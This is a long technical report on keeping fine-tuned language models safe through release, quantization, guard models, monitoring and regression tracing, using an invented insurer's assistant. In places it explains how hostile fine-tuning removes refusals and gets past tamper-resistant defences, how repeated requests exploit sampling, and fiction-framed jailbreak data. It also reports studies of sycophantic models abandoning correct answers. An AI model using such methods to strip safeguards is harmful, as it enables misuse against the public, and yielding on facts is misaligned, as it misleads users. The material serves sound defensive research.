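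The delay could still have helped by giving defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws. That time may be getting shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It sorts models by the risk that remains after mitigation, including the risk from maliciously modified copies:

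| Zone | Release |
|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable risk | Full publication, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow: tolerable only with further measures | Staged publication, access for vetted researchers, or hosting without publishing the weights |
| Red: unacceptable risk | No release until a new evaluation |

The framework states that it is necessary to test a model's capabilities after hostile fine-tuning. It gives GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because vetted security partners tested the model first, but it does not mention any hostile fine-tuning of GLM-5.3. The framework requires only a simplified evaluation for models that are much less capable than the best closed models, and the insurer's assistant would probably be one of these.

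### Training refusals to resist removal

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 methods and found two main strategies. Anchoring is meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the attacker teach harmful behaviour, but the model should lose its general ability in the process.

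Many anchoring methods minimise a loss of roughly this form:

```
worst-case loss = max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ in the set Δ
```

Here θ is the model's weights and Δ is the set of changes to them that the defender prepares for. The loss L is high when the model stops refusing harmful requests or does badly on ordinary ones. The defender therefore trains for weights that keep L low even under the worst change in Δ. Vaccine applies the same idea to the model's internal representations.

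Nothing keeps an attacker inside Δ. Suppose a defence covers changes up to a length of 1, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.002 in the same direction. After 500 steps the attack reaches the edge of the protected region, and the attacker can continue past it. Other methods train the model to withstand a short simulated attack, which gives no assurance against a longer one.

Zloczower and colleagues tested this prediction with six methods, including Vaccine, on four open-weight models at three learning rates, which gave 72 protected runs. They fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs. All 72 resulting models were more harmful than they were at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six protected versions scored within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

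There were partial exceptions. The VAA method kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which makes it less useful to an attacker. But a developer can't know how long an attacker will train, so holding up for a fixed number of training steps is weak evidence of lasting protection.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes locking a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for example by encryption, and leaving the rest open to fine-tuning. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the locked part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. Even if it does, a well-funded group would try these attacks, so the defence remains untested against the people most likely to do serious harm.

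### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter first searched for terms from a blocklist. The strictest version removed every document with at least two matches, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which put many back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

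The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models that had only post-training defences.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous material, but it didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Filtering could therefore protect against accidental damage by downstream users as well as deliberate attacks. The insurer can't filter the pretraining data of a model it didn't build, but it can start from a model whose developer filtered the data.

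Filtered models can still use dangerous information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less computing than OpenAI assumed for attacks on gpt-oss.

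OpenAI tried a milder reduction, roughly halving several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have this reduction, and found no clear effect on biology scores. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a strict filter removes nearly all the documents that contain a fact, while a model can probably still learn the fact from half of them.

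Filtering may work less well for other dangers. Thinking Machines suggests that much hazardous biology depends on specific findings in particular documents, but warns that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge. Hacking knowledge should be harder to filter out because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares filtering favourably with tamper-resistant unlearning, which has withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training.

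### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in law

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it, among other duties. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of the modified version. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

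As a rule of thumb, a modification counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, Freshfields notes. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

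The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. In November, Tse and colleagues still described the test as significant change. The one-third figure could change, because the European Commission's (2025) guidelines provide for their own review.

An ordinary LoRA run falls far below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Suppose the insurer's starting model has 8 billion parameters and its examples average 500 tokens:

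```
examples processed = 846 steps × 64         = 54,144
tokens processed   = 54,144 × 500           ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷
computing power    = 6 × 8×10⁹ × 2.7×10⁷    ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations
lowest threshold   = 10²³ / 3               ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations
```

The threshold is about 26,000 times the compute the run used. The true ratio is higher, because the estimate for the run includes updates to the frozen weights, which LoRA doesn't compute. To reach the threshold, the insurer would have to process about 1.4 billion examples.

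The difference is even wider for a larger model. Willison's figures for Inkling, 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, imply about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is roughly 550,000 times what the insurer would need to fine-tune Inkling on the same claims data.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger, however. Removing a model's refusals takes little of it, so a person who publishes an unsafe version would normally fall below the threshold too. The Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative. The insurer may also have duties under the parts of the Act that cover finished applications.

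US state laws exclude most fine-tuners in a different way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to meet duties such as publishing a safety framework. The laws concern developers of frontier models, which California defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a large insurer would not be covered on revenue alone.

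Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

### What a model card should report

Most fine-tuners therefore decide for themselves what to tell users. They usually do so in a model card, a description published alongside the weights. When Han and Takahashi looked for public models to audit, they scored cards on whether they stated the task, training method, dataset and safety information. A useful card also needs test results, because a statement that the parent model was safe says little about the fine-tune. The insurer's card might contain these entries, with invented results:

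| Entry | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| Origin | Exact revision of the starting model; LoRA training on 17,148 claims questions and 900 safety examples |
| General safety | Harmful compliance 3% before and 4% after; over-refusal 6% before and 7% after, with intervals and the names of the prompt sets |
| Insurance safety | Results on requests to forge invoices, inflate claims or discriminate between claimants |
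| Test conditions | English only; no guard model; results with and without the system prompt; the judge model and its measured error rates |
| Hostile modification | With refusals removed, no better than the modified parent at hazardous biology or hacking |
| Privacy | None of 50 planted policy numbers recovered (upper limit 5.8%) |
| Not tested | Other languages, quantized copies, use with software tools |
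| Advice to users | Test again after any further fine-tuning; where to report faults |

The results without a guard model matter most, because many users will run the assistant that way. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, Tse and colleagues recommend that the model card also state whether safety monitoring covers the reasoning or only the final answer. The insurer should report failure rates by category but leave out the prompts that caused the failures, because they could help attackers.

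Even a good model card may not reach everyone who uses the model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that restrictions on use often disappear when people modify a model and re-upload it, and test results could disappear the same way.

### Should fine-tuners have to retest?

The strongest reason for a legal duty is that the fine-tuner has the training data and the finished model before anyone else relies on it. The original developer can't test thousands of versions it has never seen. Users can't assume that the original model's test results still apply, because an audit of 100 models by Khan and colleagues found large and inconsistent changes. Most companies can also afford a basic check, which only requires running several hundred prompts on two models.

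A duty on every fine-tuner would still be hard to justify. Many public fine-tunes have few users and come from individuals who are experimenting. People who remove safeguards on purpose would ignore the rule or publish anonymously. Fine-tuners might also train their models to refuse more just to pass the required benchmark, without making them safer in use.

It could also shift responsibility away from the original developers, who decide whether to filter the pretraining data and whether to publish the examples that taught the model to refuse. If ordinary fine-tuning removes those refusals, the weakness is partly in the original model. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications.

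A better rule would depend on how people will use the model, and would exempt private experiments. A company that serves a fine-tune to customers or publishes it for general use should have to compare it with its parent and report the results. It should also have to test for domain-specific harms if the model will influence decisions about credit, insurance or medical care. Tests after hostile modification make sense when the parent is close to the frontier or the new data could teach dangerous skills.

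Hosting platforms could do some of the testing for small publishers. Once a fine-tune passes a certain number of downloads, the platform could run the same prompts on it and its parent model, since it often stores both, and show the difference in results on the fine-tune's page.

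## Deploying the approved model and watching it in use

The model that customers use often differs slightly from the one that passed the release gate. Between approval and deployment, the insurer's engineers may compress the weights, merge the adapter, edit the system prompt or raise the temperature, and each of these changes can alter what the model refuses. Ferrara (2026), in *the model you audit is not the model you ship*, observes that people apply the original model's evaluation to the compressed version and rarely recheck it.

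### Quantized copies

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, for example the steps of 0.1 from −0.8 to 0.7. Suppose an adapter moves one weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and another from 0.34 to 0.36. If the insurer merges the adapter and then quantizes, the first weight rounds to 0.3 with or without the adapter, so the adapter's change is lost. The second rounds to 0.3 without the adapter and 0.4 with it, which is five times the change that training made. Keeping the adapter separate preserves it exactly, but it is then added to rounded weights. Merging at full precision should change very little, provided the team merges the adapter into the same weights it was trained with.

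*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with less compressed reference versions of each. The table shows how many stayed within two points of the reference on text quality, or improved on it, while refusals fell by at least ten points. The number after Q is roughly the bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values.

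| Format | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 |

In the worst case, refusal fell by 68 points in a version of Llama-3.2-1B quantized with GPTQ, while its quality score rose by eight. However, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found AWQ quantization mostly harmless. Attacks succeeded no more often after quantization on seven of the nine models tested, but on the weakest, SmolLM3-3B, the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

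A November 2026 experiment suggests why such audits disagree. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to four bits cut the share of disguised harmful requests it fulfilled from 45.0% to 34.8%. The quantized model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, versus 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change.

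Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size, which had an average effect close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which differs between formats and models, so nobody can predict it from the number of bits. General quality checks cannot replace a safety test either. At half the real rounding error, Llama's predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, but the share of harmful requests it fulfilled had already fallen by 5.8 points. No 8-bit version changed significantly in these tests, so eight bits is the safer choice where memory allows.

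Serving software can also quantize the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that on 320 HarmBench prompts, a 4-bit cache turned 20.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals into compliance, but only 0.4% of Gemma-2-9B's. Mistral's overall refusal rate fell by only 2.2 percentage points because it also started refusing requests it had previously answered.

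Even the mix of requests that a server processes together can change a model's answers. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) covers models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. With one common 8-bit method, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many multiple-choice answers as quantization did. A test that sends prompts one at a time may not reproduce how the model behaves on a busy server.

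### Templates, system prompts and sampling

A good test result may not hold if the template changes. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school maths using only the standard chat markers, then tested the same model with five templates on 400 harmful requests.

| Template at test time | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
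| Minimal plain text | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Plain text with Alpaca's wording | 33.5% | 20.8% |
| Chat markers, as in training | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Chat markers with Alpaca's wording | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Chat markers with a safety prompt | 1.1% | 30.0% |

The safety prompt worked best when the model had been trained without it. A model trained and run with the prompt gave harmful answers 18.1% of the time. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment, although in this test doing so lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Llama 2 is an old model, so a team should check that the advice holds for its own. The more recent *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that the training template matters. A small Llama model trained to imitate a larger one became both useful and unsafe sooner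 when it used the chat template.

System prompts mainly change how willing a model is to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight kinds of prompt on 13 models and separated willingness from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones:

```
discrimination  d' = z(H) − z(F)
criterion       c  = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]
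```

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share to a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0. A higher d' means the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower c means it refuses more of both. The kind of prompt had a much larger and more consistent effect on c than on d'.

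The system prompt in *PsychoSafe* (2026), for example, raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By these formulas, d' rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

Raising the temperature makes refusals less consistent. Prasad and Pal's measure of how often a model's decisions flip reached 53% at a temperature of 1.0, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Users can exploit this by repeating a request. If a harmful request succeeds one time in ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

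The insurer's release gate therefore has to use the exact quantized file, the adapter as the server applies it, and the live cache precision and serving software, as well as the live template, system prompt and sampling settings. The insurer should repeat the comparison after any change to these, even to one sentence of the system prompt.

### Releasing in stages

Suppose the claims assistant receives 20,000 requests a day. In the shadow phase, customers still see only the old version's answers, and the new version's tool calls go to the test copy of the claims system. Shadow traffic is a poor test of long conversations because each customer's next message responds to the old version's answer.

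In the canary phase, the insurer should assign people to versions by customer, so that nobody switches models halfway through a conversation. The old version keeps serving everyone else, which lets the insurer compare the two versions over the same days and news events.

The insurer sets the conditions for stopping the release in advance, as it does the limits in its release gate. A payment without approval, or one customer's details appearing in another's conversation, should stop the release at once. Less serious problems should stop it only when they exceed a set margin, for example when the over-refusal rate in reviewed conversations is more than two percentage points above the old version's. The insurer should also record in the plan who can stop the release at night. Stopping the release should automatically return all customers to the old version.

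The length of each stage determines which failures can show up. If a failure occurs independently in a share p of requests, the chance of at least one in n requests is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, 10,000 requests give a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000. An invented schedule for the insurer shows how this works out:

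| Stage | Share of customers | Days | Answers from new version | Chance that the failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | none | 2 | 40,000 | 98% |
| First canary | 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Second canary | 10% | 5 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Expansion | 50% | 3 | 30,000 | 95% |

A ten-minute canary at 10% of traffic, as in the textbook exercise described earlier, would cover about 14 of the insurer's requests. That is enough to catch a crash but almost useless for detecting rare harm.

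The insurer also has to detect the failure when it happens. If automated checks catch 80% of cases, it needs about 37,500 requests for a 95% chance of catching one. If it relies on staff who read a random 1% of conversations, it needs 3 million requests, or 150 days of traffic.

### Why most alarms are false

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 answers:

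| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 98,990 |

Only nine of the 1,009 flagged answers, or 0.9%, are harmful. If the true failure rate doubled, flags would rise to 1,018. Chance alone can easily move the total by 60 in either direction, so a chart of flagged answers would not reveal the doubling. But if customers started asking about a subject that raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, the chart would show 100 extra flags.

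Real judges can have much higher false-alarm rates. Abbas and colleagues compared the classifier WildGuard with human labels on 86 answers to harmful requests. Their percentages imply that it caught 22 of 27 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 59 (about 10%). Ordinary claims questions should trigger fewer false alarms, but the insurer has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

A second, slower judge can reduce the number of answers staff have to read. If it keeps eight of the nine real failures and 5% of the 1,000 false alarms, they read 58 instead of 1,009. This works less well if both judges make the same mistakes, as the judges Schwinn and colleagues tested sometimes did.

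### Guard models

Nikkumbh and colleagues list several guard models, including Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard. They also mention OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy the user writes.

Suppose 5,000 of the insurer's 600,000 monthly requests are harmful and the assistant helps with 4% of the harmful ones. A guard that caught 80% of those 200 answers would leave 40. It may catch fewer, because wording that gets a harmful request past the assistant may also get it past the guard. If the guard also blocked 1% of harmless requests, it would turn away 5,950 of them a month. The insurer therefore needs to test the assistant both with and without the guard.

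A team that fine-tunes a guard model on its own data can damage the model, even if the data is harmless. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and tested each on 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero, and all its outputs became too ambiguous to classify. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard's rose from 5% to 15%.

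The size of these effects is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues searched the outputs for keywords, which works poorly for guards because many return a short label instead of a refusal. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's outputs counted as ambiguous. Several internal measures for Granite Guardian fell to exactly zero, which could mean the run failed numerically. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also trains a model to answer instructions, but guards are meant to classify them.

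Fine-tuning on guard tasks seems much less destructive. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that training the smallest Qwen3Guard model to handle new kinds of input lowered its average score on eight standard benchmarks by only 0.35 points. However, a guard trained on too narrow a policy can still fail under other policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that an image guard trained on one extreme of five policy levels labelled everything safe under the other four.

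The insurer can avoid the risk by adapting the guard without retraining it. *LiSA* (2026) keeps the guard fixed and stores rules drawn from mistakes that users report. Guards that reason before giving a verdict may also handle a custom policy better, though *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) measured an advantage of only 3% to 4%.

The insurer should give whichever guard it uses its own version number, tests and release gate. Every hour, it should also send the live guard a few requests that the guard ought to block, and raise an alarm if one gets through. Software around the guard should treat an unreadable verdict as a fault. If it allowed every request not marked "unsafe", a guard that output only nonsense would let everything through.

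### Logs, reviewers and user reports

To investigate a bad answer, the insurer needs the request, the earlier conversation, any documents the model received, the answer, and every tool call with its result. It also needs the time, the exact model version and settings, and the guard's verdicts. If two versions were running that day, a log that records the model only as "claims assistant" doesn't identify which one gave the answer.

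Claims conversations contain medical and financial details, so the insurer must limit what it keeps and who can read it. It might store technical fields for two years but delete conversation text after 30 days unless the case is under investigation. A privacy filter should remove names and policy numbers before reviewers see the text. An edited conversation may no longer reproduce the failure, so a few authorised investigators may need access to the original, with each access recorded.

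As in release testing, reviewers should read a random sample of answers as well as the flagged ones, but a random sample can easily miss rare failures. If reviewers read 300 unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful answers among unflagged ones could still be nearly 1%. The insurer can have reviewers spend the rest of their time on conversations where harm is more likely or more serious, such as long ones, those that involve payments, and those in languages with little test coverage. To estimate an overall rate, it must then weight each group's results by that group's share of traffic.

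User reports can reveal problems that no test covered, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. They are a biased sample, because customers have a reason to report the assistant for refusing a harmless question but not for giving them harmful help they wanted. The report button should attach the conversation's log entry automatically, since few customers know which version they were using.

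### Has the model changed, or its users?

A rise in harmful answers can come from either. Suppose the assistant gives harmful help on 4% of disguised harmful requests and 0.01% of all other requests. The table shows two ways the rate could more than double from June to July.

| | Disguised harmful requests, share of traffic | Harmful help with those requests | Harmful answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
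| June | 1% | 4% | 50 |
| July, if users changed | 3% | 4% | 130 |
| July, if the model changed | 1% | 12% | 130 |

Fixed probe prompts can help show whether a rise in harmful answers comes from a change in the users or in the service. Every night, the insurer sends the same few hundred harmful requests and harmless lookalikes through the route that customers use, and marks them so that they don't count as real traffic. If harmful answers rise while the probe results stay steady, the users have probably changed. Worse probe results mean that something in the service has changed, even if the engineers don't know of a change.

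A few changed answers should not trigger the alarm. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit versions changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. The insurer should base the alarm on the difference in rates, using the paired comparison from its release gate and allowing for normal variation between runs. A single change means more on a prompt that the model has always refused. Larsen found that 89% of copyright requests were treated inconsistently across 20 runs, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were, so one new failure on self-harm deserves immediate attention.

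Probes cover only the attacks that their writers thought of. The insurer can also replay a sample of June's and July's requests through an archived copy of the June configuration. If that copy does worse on July's requests than on June's, users' requests have changed. If the live service does worse than the archived copy on June's requests, the model or its settings have changed. The insurer can check whether the judge has changed by having it relabel a stored set of old answers. The insurer should keep the request samples small and remove personal details, because replaying requests means keeping customers' messages for longer.

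## Finding what caused a safety regression

Suppose the insurer has added a second training stage, DPO on pairs of answers ranked by its claims staff, and also switched to a smaller quantized format. The release gate blocks the new candidate because it fulfils 10% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the version in service. Blocking it protects customers, but the next candidate will probably have the same fault unless the insurer finds the cause. The cause could be the new preference data, a changed training setting, the quantization or the judge model.

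### From a failure to the stage that introduced it

The insurer starts by reproducing the failure with the same weights, template, system prompt and sampling settings. It runs each prompt many times at the temperature used in production, because a single run at temperature zero may miss a failure that happens only occasionally.

Next, people read a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which is which, to check that the rise isn't a judge error. The insurer then tests the old and new weights in both formats. These results are invented:

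| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 4% | 5% |
| New weights | 9% | 10% |

The new weights add five points in either format, and the new format adds one. Testing only the two versions as deployed would have shown a six-point rise without separating the two effects.

Since most of the rise comes from the weights, the insurer runs the same prompts on a checkpoint from each stage. If harmful compliance is 3% in the starting model, 4% after SFT and 9% after DPO, most of the rise happened during preference training. Checkpoints saved during that stage can show whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

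In the last step, controlled retraining, the insurer repeats the DPO stage from the same SFT checkpoint, changing one thing at a time, such as the learning rate or one source of data. It also repeats the original run with several seeds, because the seed alone can shift harmful compliance by several points. If eight settings changed and only one is responsible, the insurer can find it in three rounds by undoing half of the remaining candidate changes each time. This shortcut can fail if two changes cause harm only in combination.

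*GAW-PO* (2026), a study of preference training methods, reports that one full DPO run of Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs takes roughly 40 GPU-hours, or $100 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Testing five variants with three seeds each would cost about $1,500, so narrowing down the possible causes first saves money.

### Olmo 3 and harmful requests framed as fiction

Preference training improved Olmo 3's general abilities but made it more likely to fulfil harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction or hypotheticals. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting neural networks, published this research three months before Ai2 (2026) described the case in September. Goodfire traced part of the regression to training pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user asks the model to play a rogue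 AI in a fictional world without ethics and to find a drug dealer.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) covers four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, three trained on Olmo 3's preference data and one on Tülu 3's. After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests than their SFT checkpoints did, but they also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a lower tendency to refuse any request. This may be why Ai2's own safety average for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B rose slightly during DPO. If an average also rewards answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, gains there can offset lost refusals.

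Predictive data debugging estimates what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of refusal. The method has five steps:

1. Run every prompt and both its answers through the model as it is before preference training, and record the active features.
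2. Group features that tend to be active together. Bhalla and colleagues obtained 814 groups.
3. Sort the pairs into sets by the features active in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. This gave 512 sets with a median of 401 pairs.
4. For each set, measure whether each feature group appears more in the preferred or the rejected answers, compared with the rest of the data.
5. Discard results that point in opposite directions in two halves of the data.

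The fourth step uses two quantities:

```
u = (features only in preferred answer − features only in rejected answer)
    / number of features in the group

Δ = average u inside the set − average u outside it
```

Suppose a group of ten features represents refusal. The preferred answer contains one of them, and the rejected answer contains the same one and five others, so u = (0 − 5)/10 = −0.5. If u averages −0.30 for fictional crime prompts and +0.05 for other prompts, then Δ = −0.35, and training should make the model refuse less often on fictional crime prompts. Subtracting the average for other prompts removes general differences between preferred and rejected answers, such as length.

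Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs. The predicted changes in feature groups correlated closely with the actual ones (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of the patterns it finds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from the preference dataset itself, so predictions may be less accurate for new kinds of request.

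The method can reveal problems that nobody would think to test for. One set of pairs rewarded fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Another taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all the links were invented.

The researchers then tried several targeted changes to the data and the training. Goodfire reports that a model trained on the corrected data again refused to answer a question about an illegally modified gun from a user claiming to be a thriller writer. But across the four models, only reward shaping, which changes the training loss to favour refusal, fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The success of reward shaping is weak evidence about the cause, because it can add more refusal than the suspect pairs removed, so deleting those pairs is a more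 direct test.

The stage where a behaviour appears may not be the only one responsible. When the researchers filtered the strange fan fiction out of the preference data, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to bring up goblins in about half its answers. To do this without weakening other skills, they had to add goblins to about 5% of both the SFT and the preference data. A team that finds a regression after DPO should therefore search the earlier data too.

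### Olmo 3 and mistaken users

A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 fixed wordings, such as "Are you sure?" All tests ran at temperature zero. Every model answered all the questions correctly at first, so differences in knowledge could not explain the results.

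Olmo 3 7B gave way 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate then stayed stable through reinforcement learning. The DPO data had two main parts, each with about 125,000 pairs. One was the recipe's strong-against-weak pairs, with Qwen3 32B's answers preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on each part separately:

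| Preference data | Share of correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12% |
| Full dataset | 32% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | Less than half of the full dataset's increase |
| Strong-against-weak pairs only | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The last two rows are the best evidence of a cause, because the prompts, answers and starting checkpoint were the same and only the labels differed.

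But the data did not obviously teach the model to give in to users. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for an update to an earlier answer. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

Blank and colleagues' explanation is that DPO teaches whatever distinguishes the model that wrote the preferred answers from the one that wrote the rejected ones, even if readers can't see it in the text. They estimated the pressure toward sycophancy as

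```
ln(s_C / s_R)
```

where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the two models give way in the same test. Qwen3 32B's rate was 22.5 times that of Qwen3 0.6B, so the value is ln 22.5 = 3.1. Reversing the labels gives −3.1, and two equally sycophantic models would give zero. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, this number correlated well with the resulting sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

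They also replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with ones from the same two Qwen models. Training on the new answers more than doubled sycophancy relative to the SFT checkpoint, while training on the original answers had slightly reduced it. They couldn't calculate the ratio for the original data because the release doesn't specify which model wrote each answer. A lineage record should therefore name the writer of each answer.

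Before tracing a regression, a team also has to decide which behaviour it means, because other tests of sycophancy gave different results. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on the same data barely changed sycophancy scores on a collection of other benchmarks, although it increased flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) presented models with a moral verdict as if it were their own earlier answer, then measured how often the models abandoned it under pressure. By this measure, the final Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B was less likely to give way than the pretrained version. The rate had risen sharply much earlier, when instruction data entered the later part of pretraining.

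### When an example counts as a cause

Ranking training examples identifies only possible causes, because an example may rank highly for sharing a topic or style with the failure without having contributed to it. To demonstrate a cause, a team has to change the suspected examples, retrain from the same checkpoint with the same settings, and compare the result with a run in which it changed the same number of randomly chosen examples. The random comparison matters because removing data also shortens training.

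Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ran this kind of test earlier on Olmo 2 7B. After DPO, the model fulfilled some harmful requests it had refused before, but only if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely they matched this change, edited the data in three ways and retrained the model.

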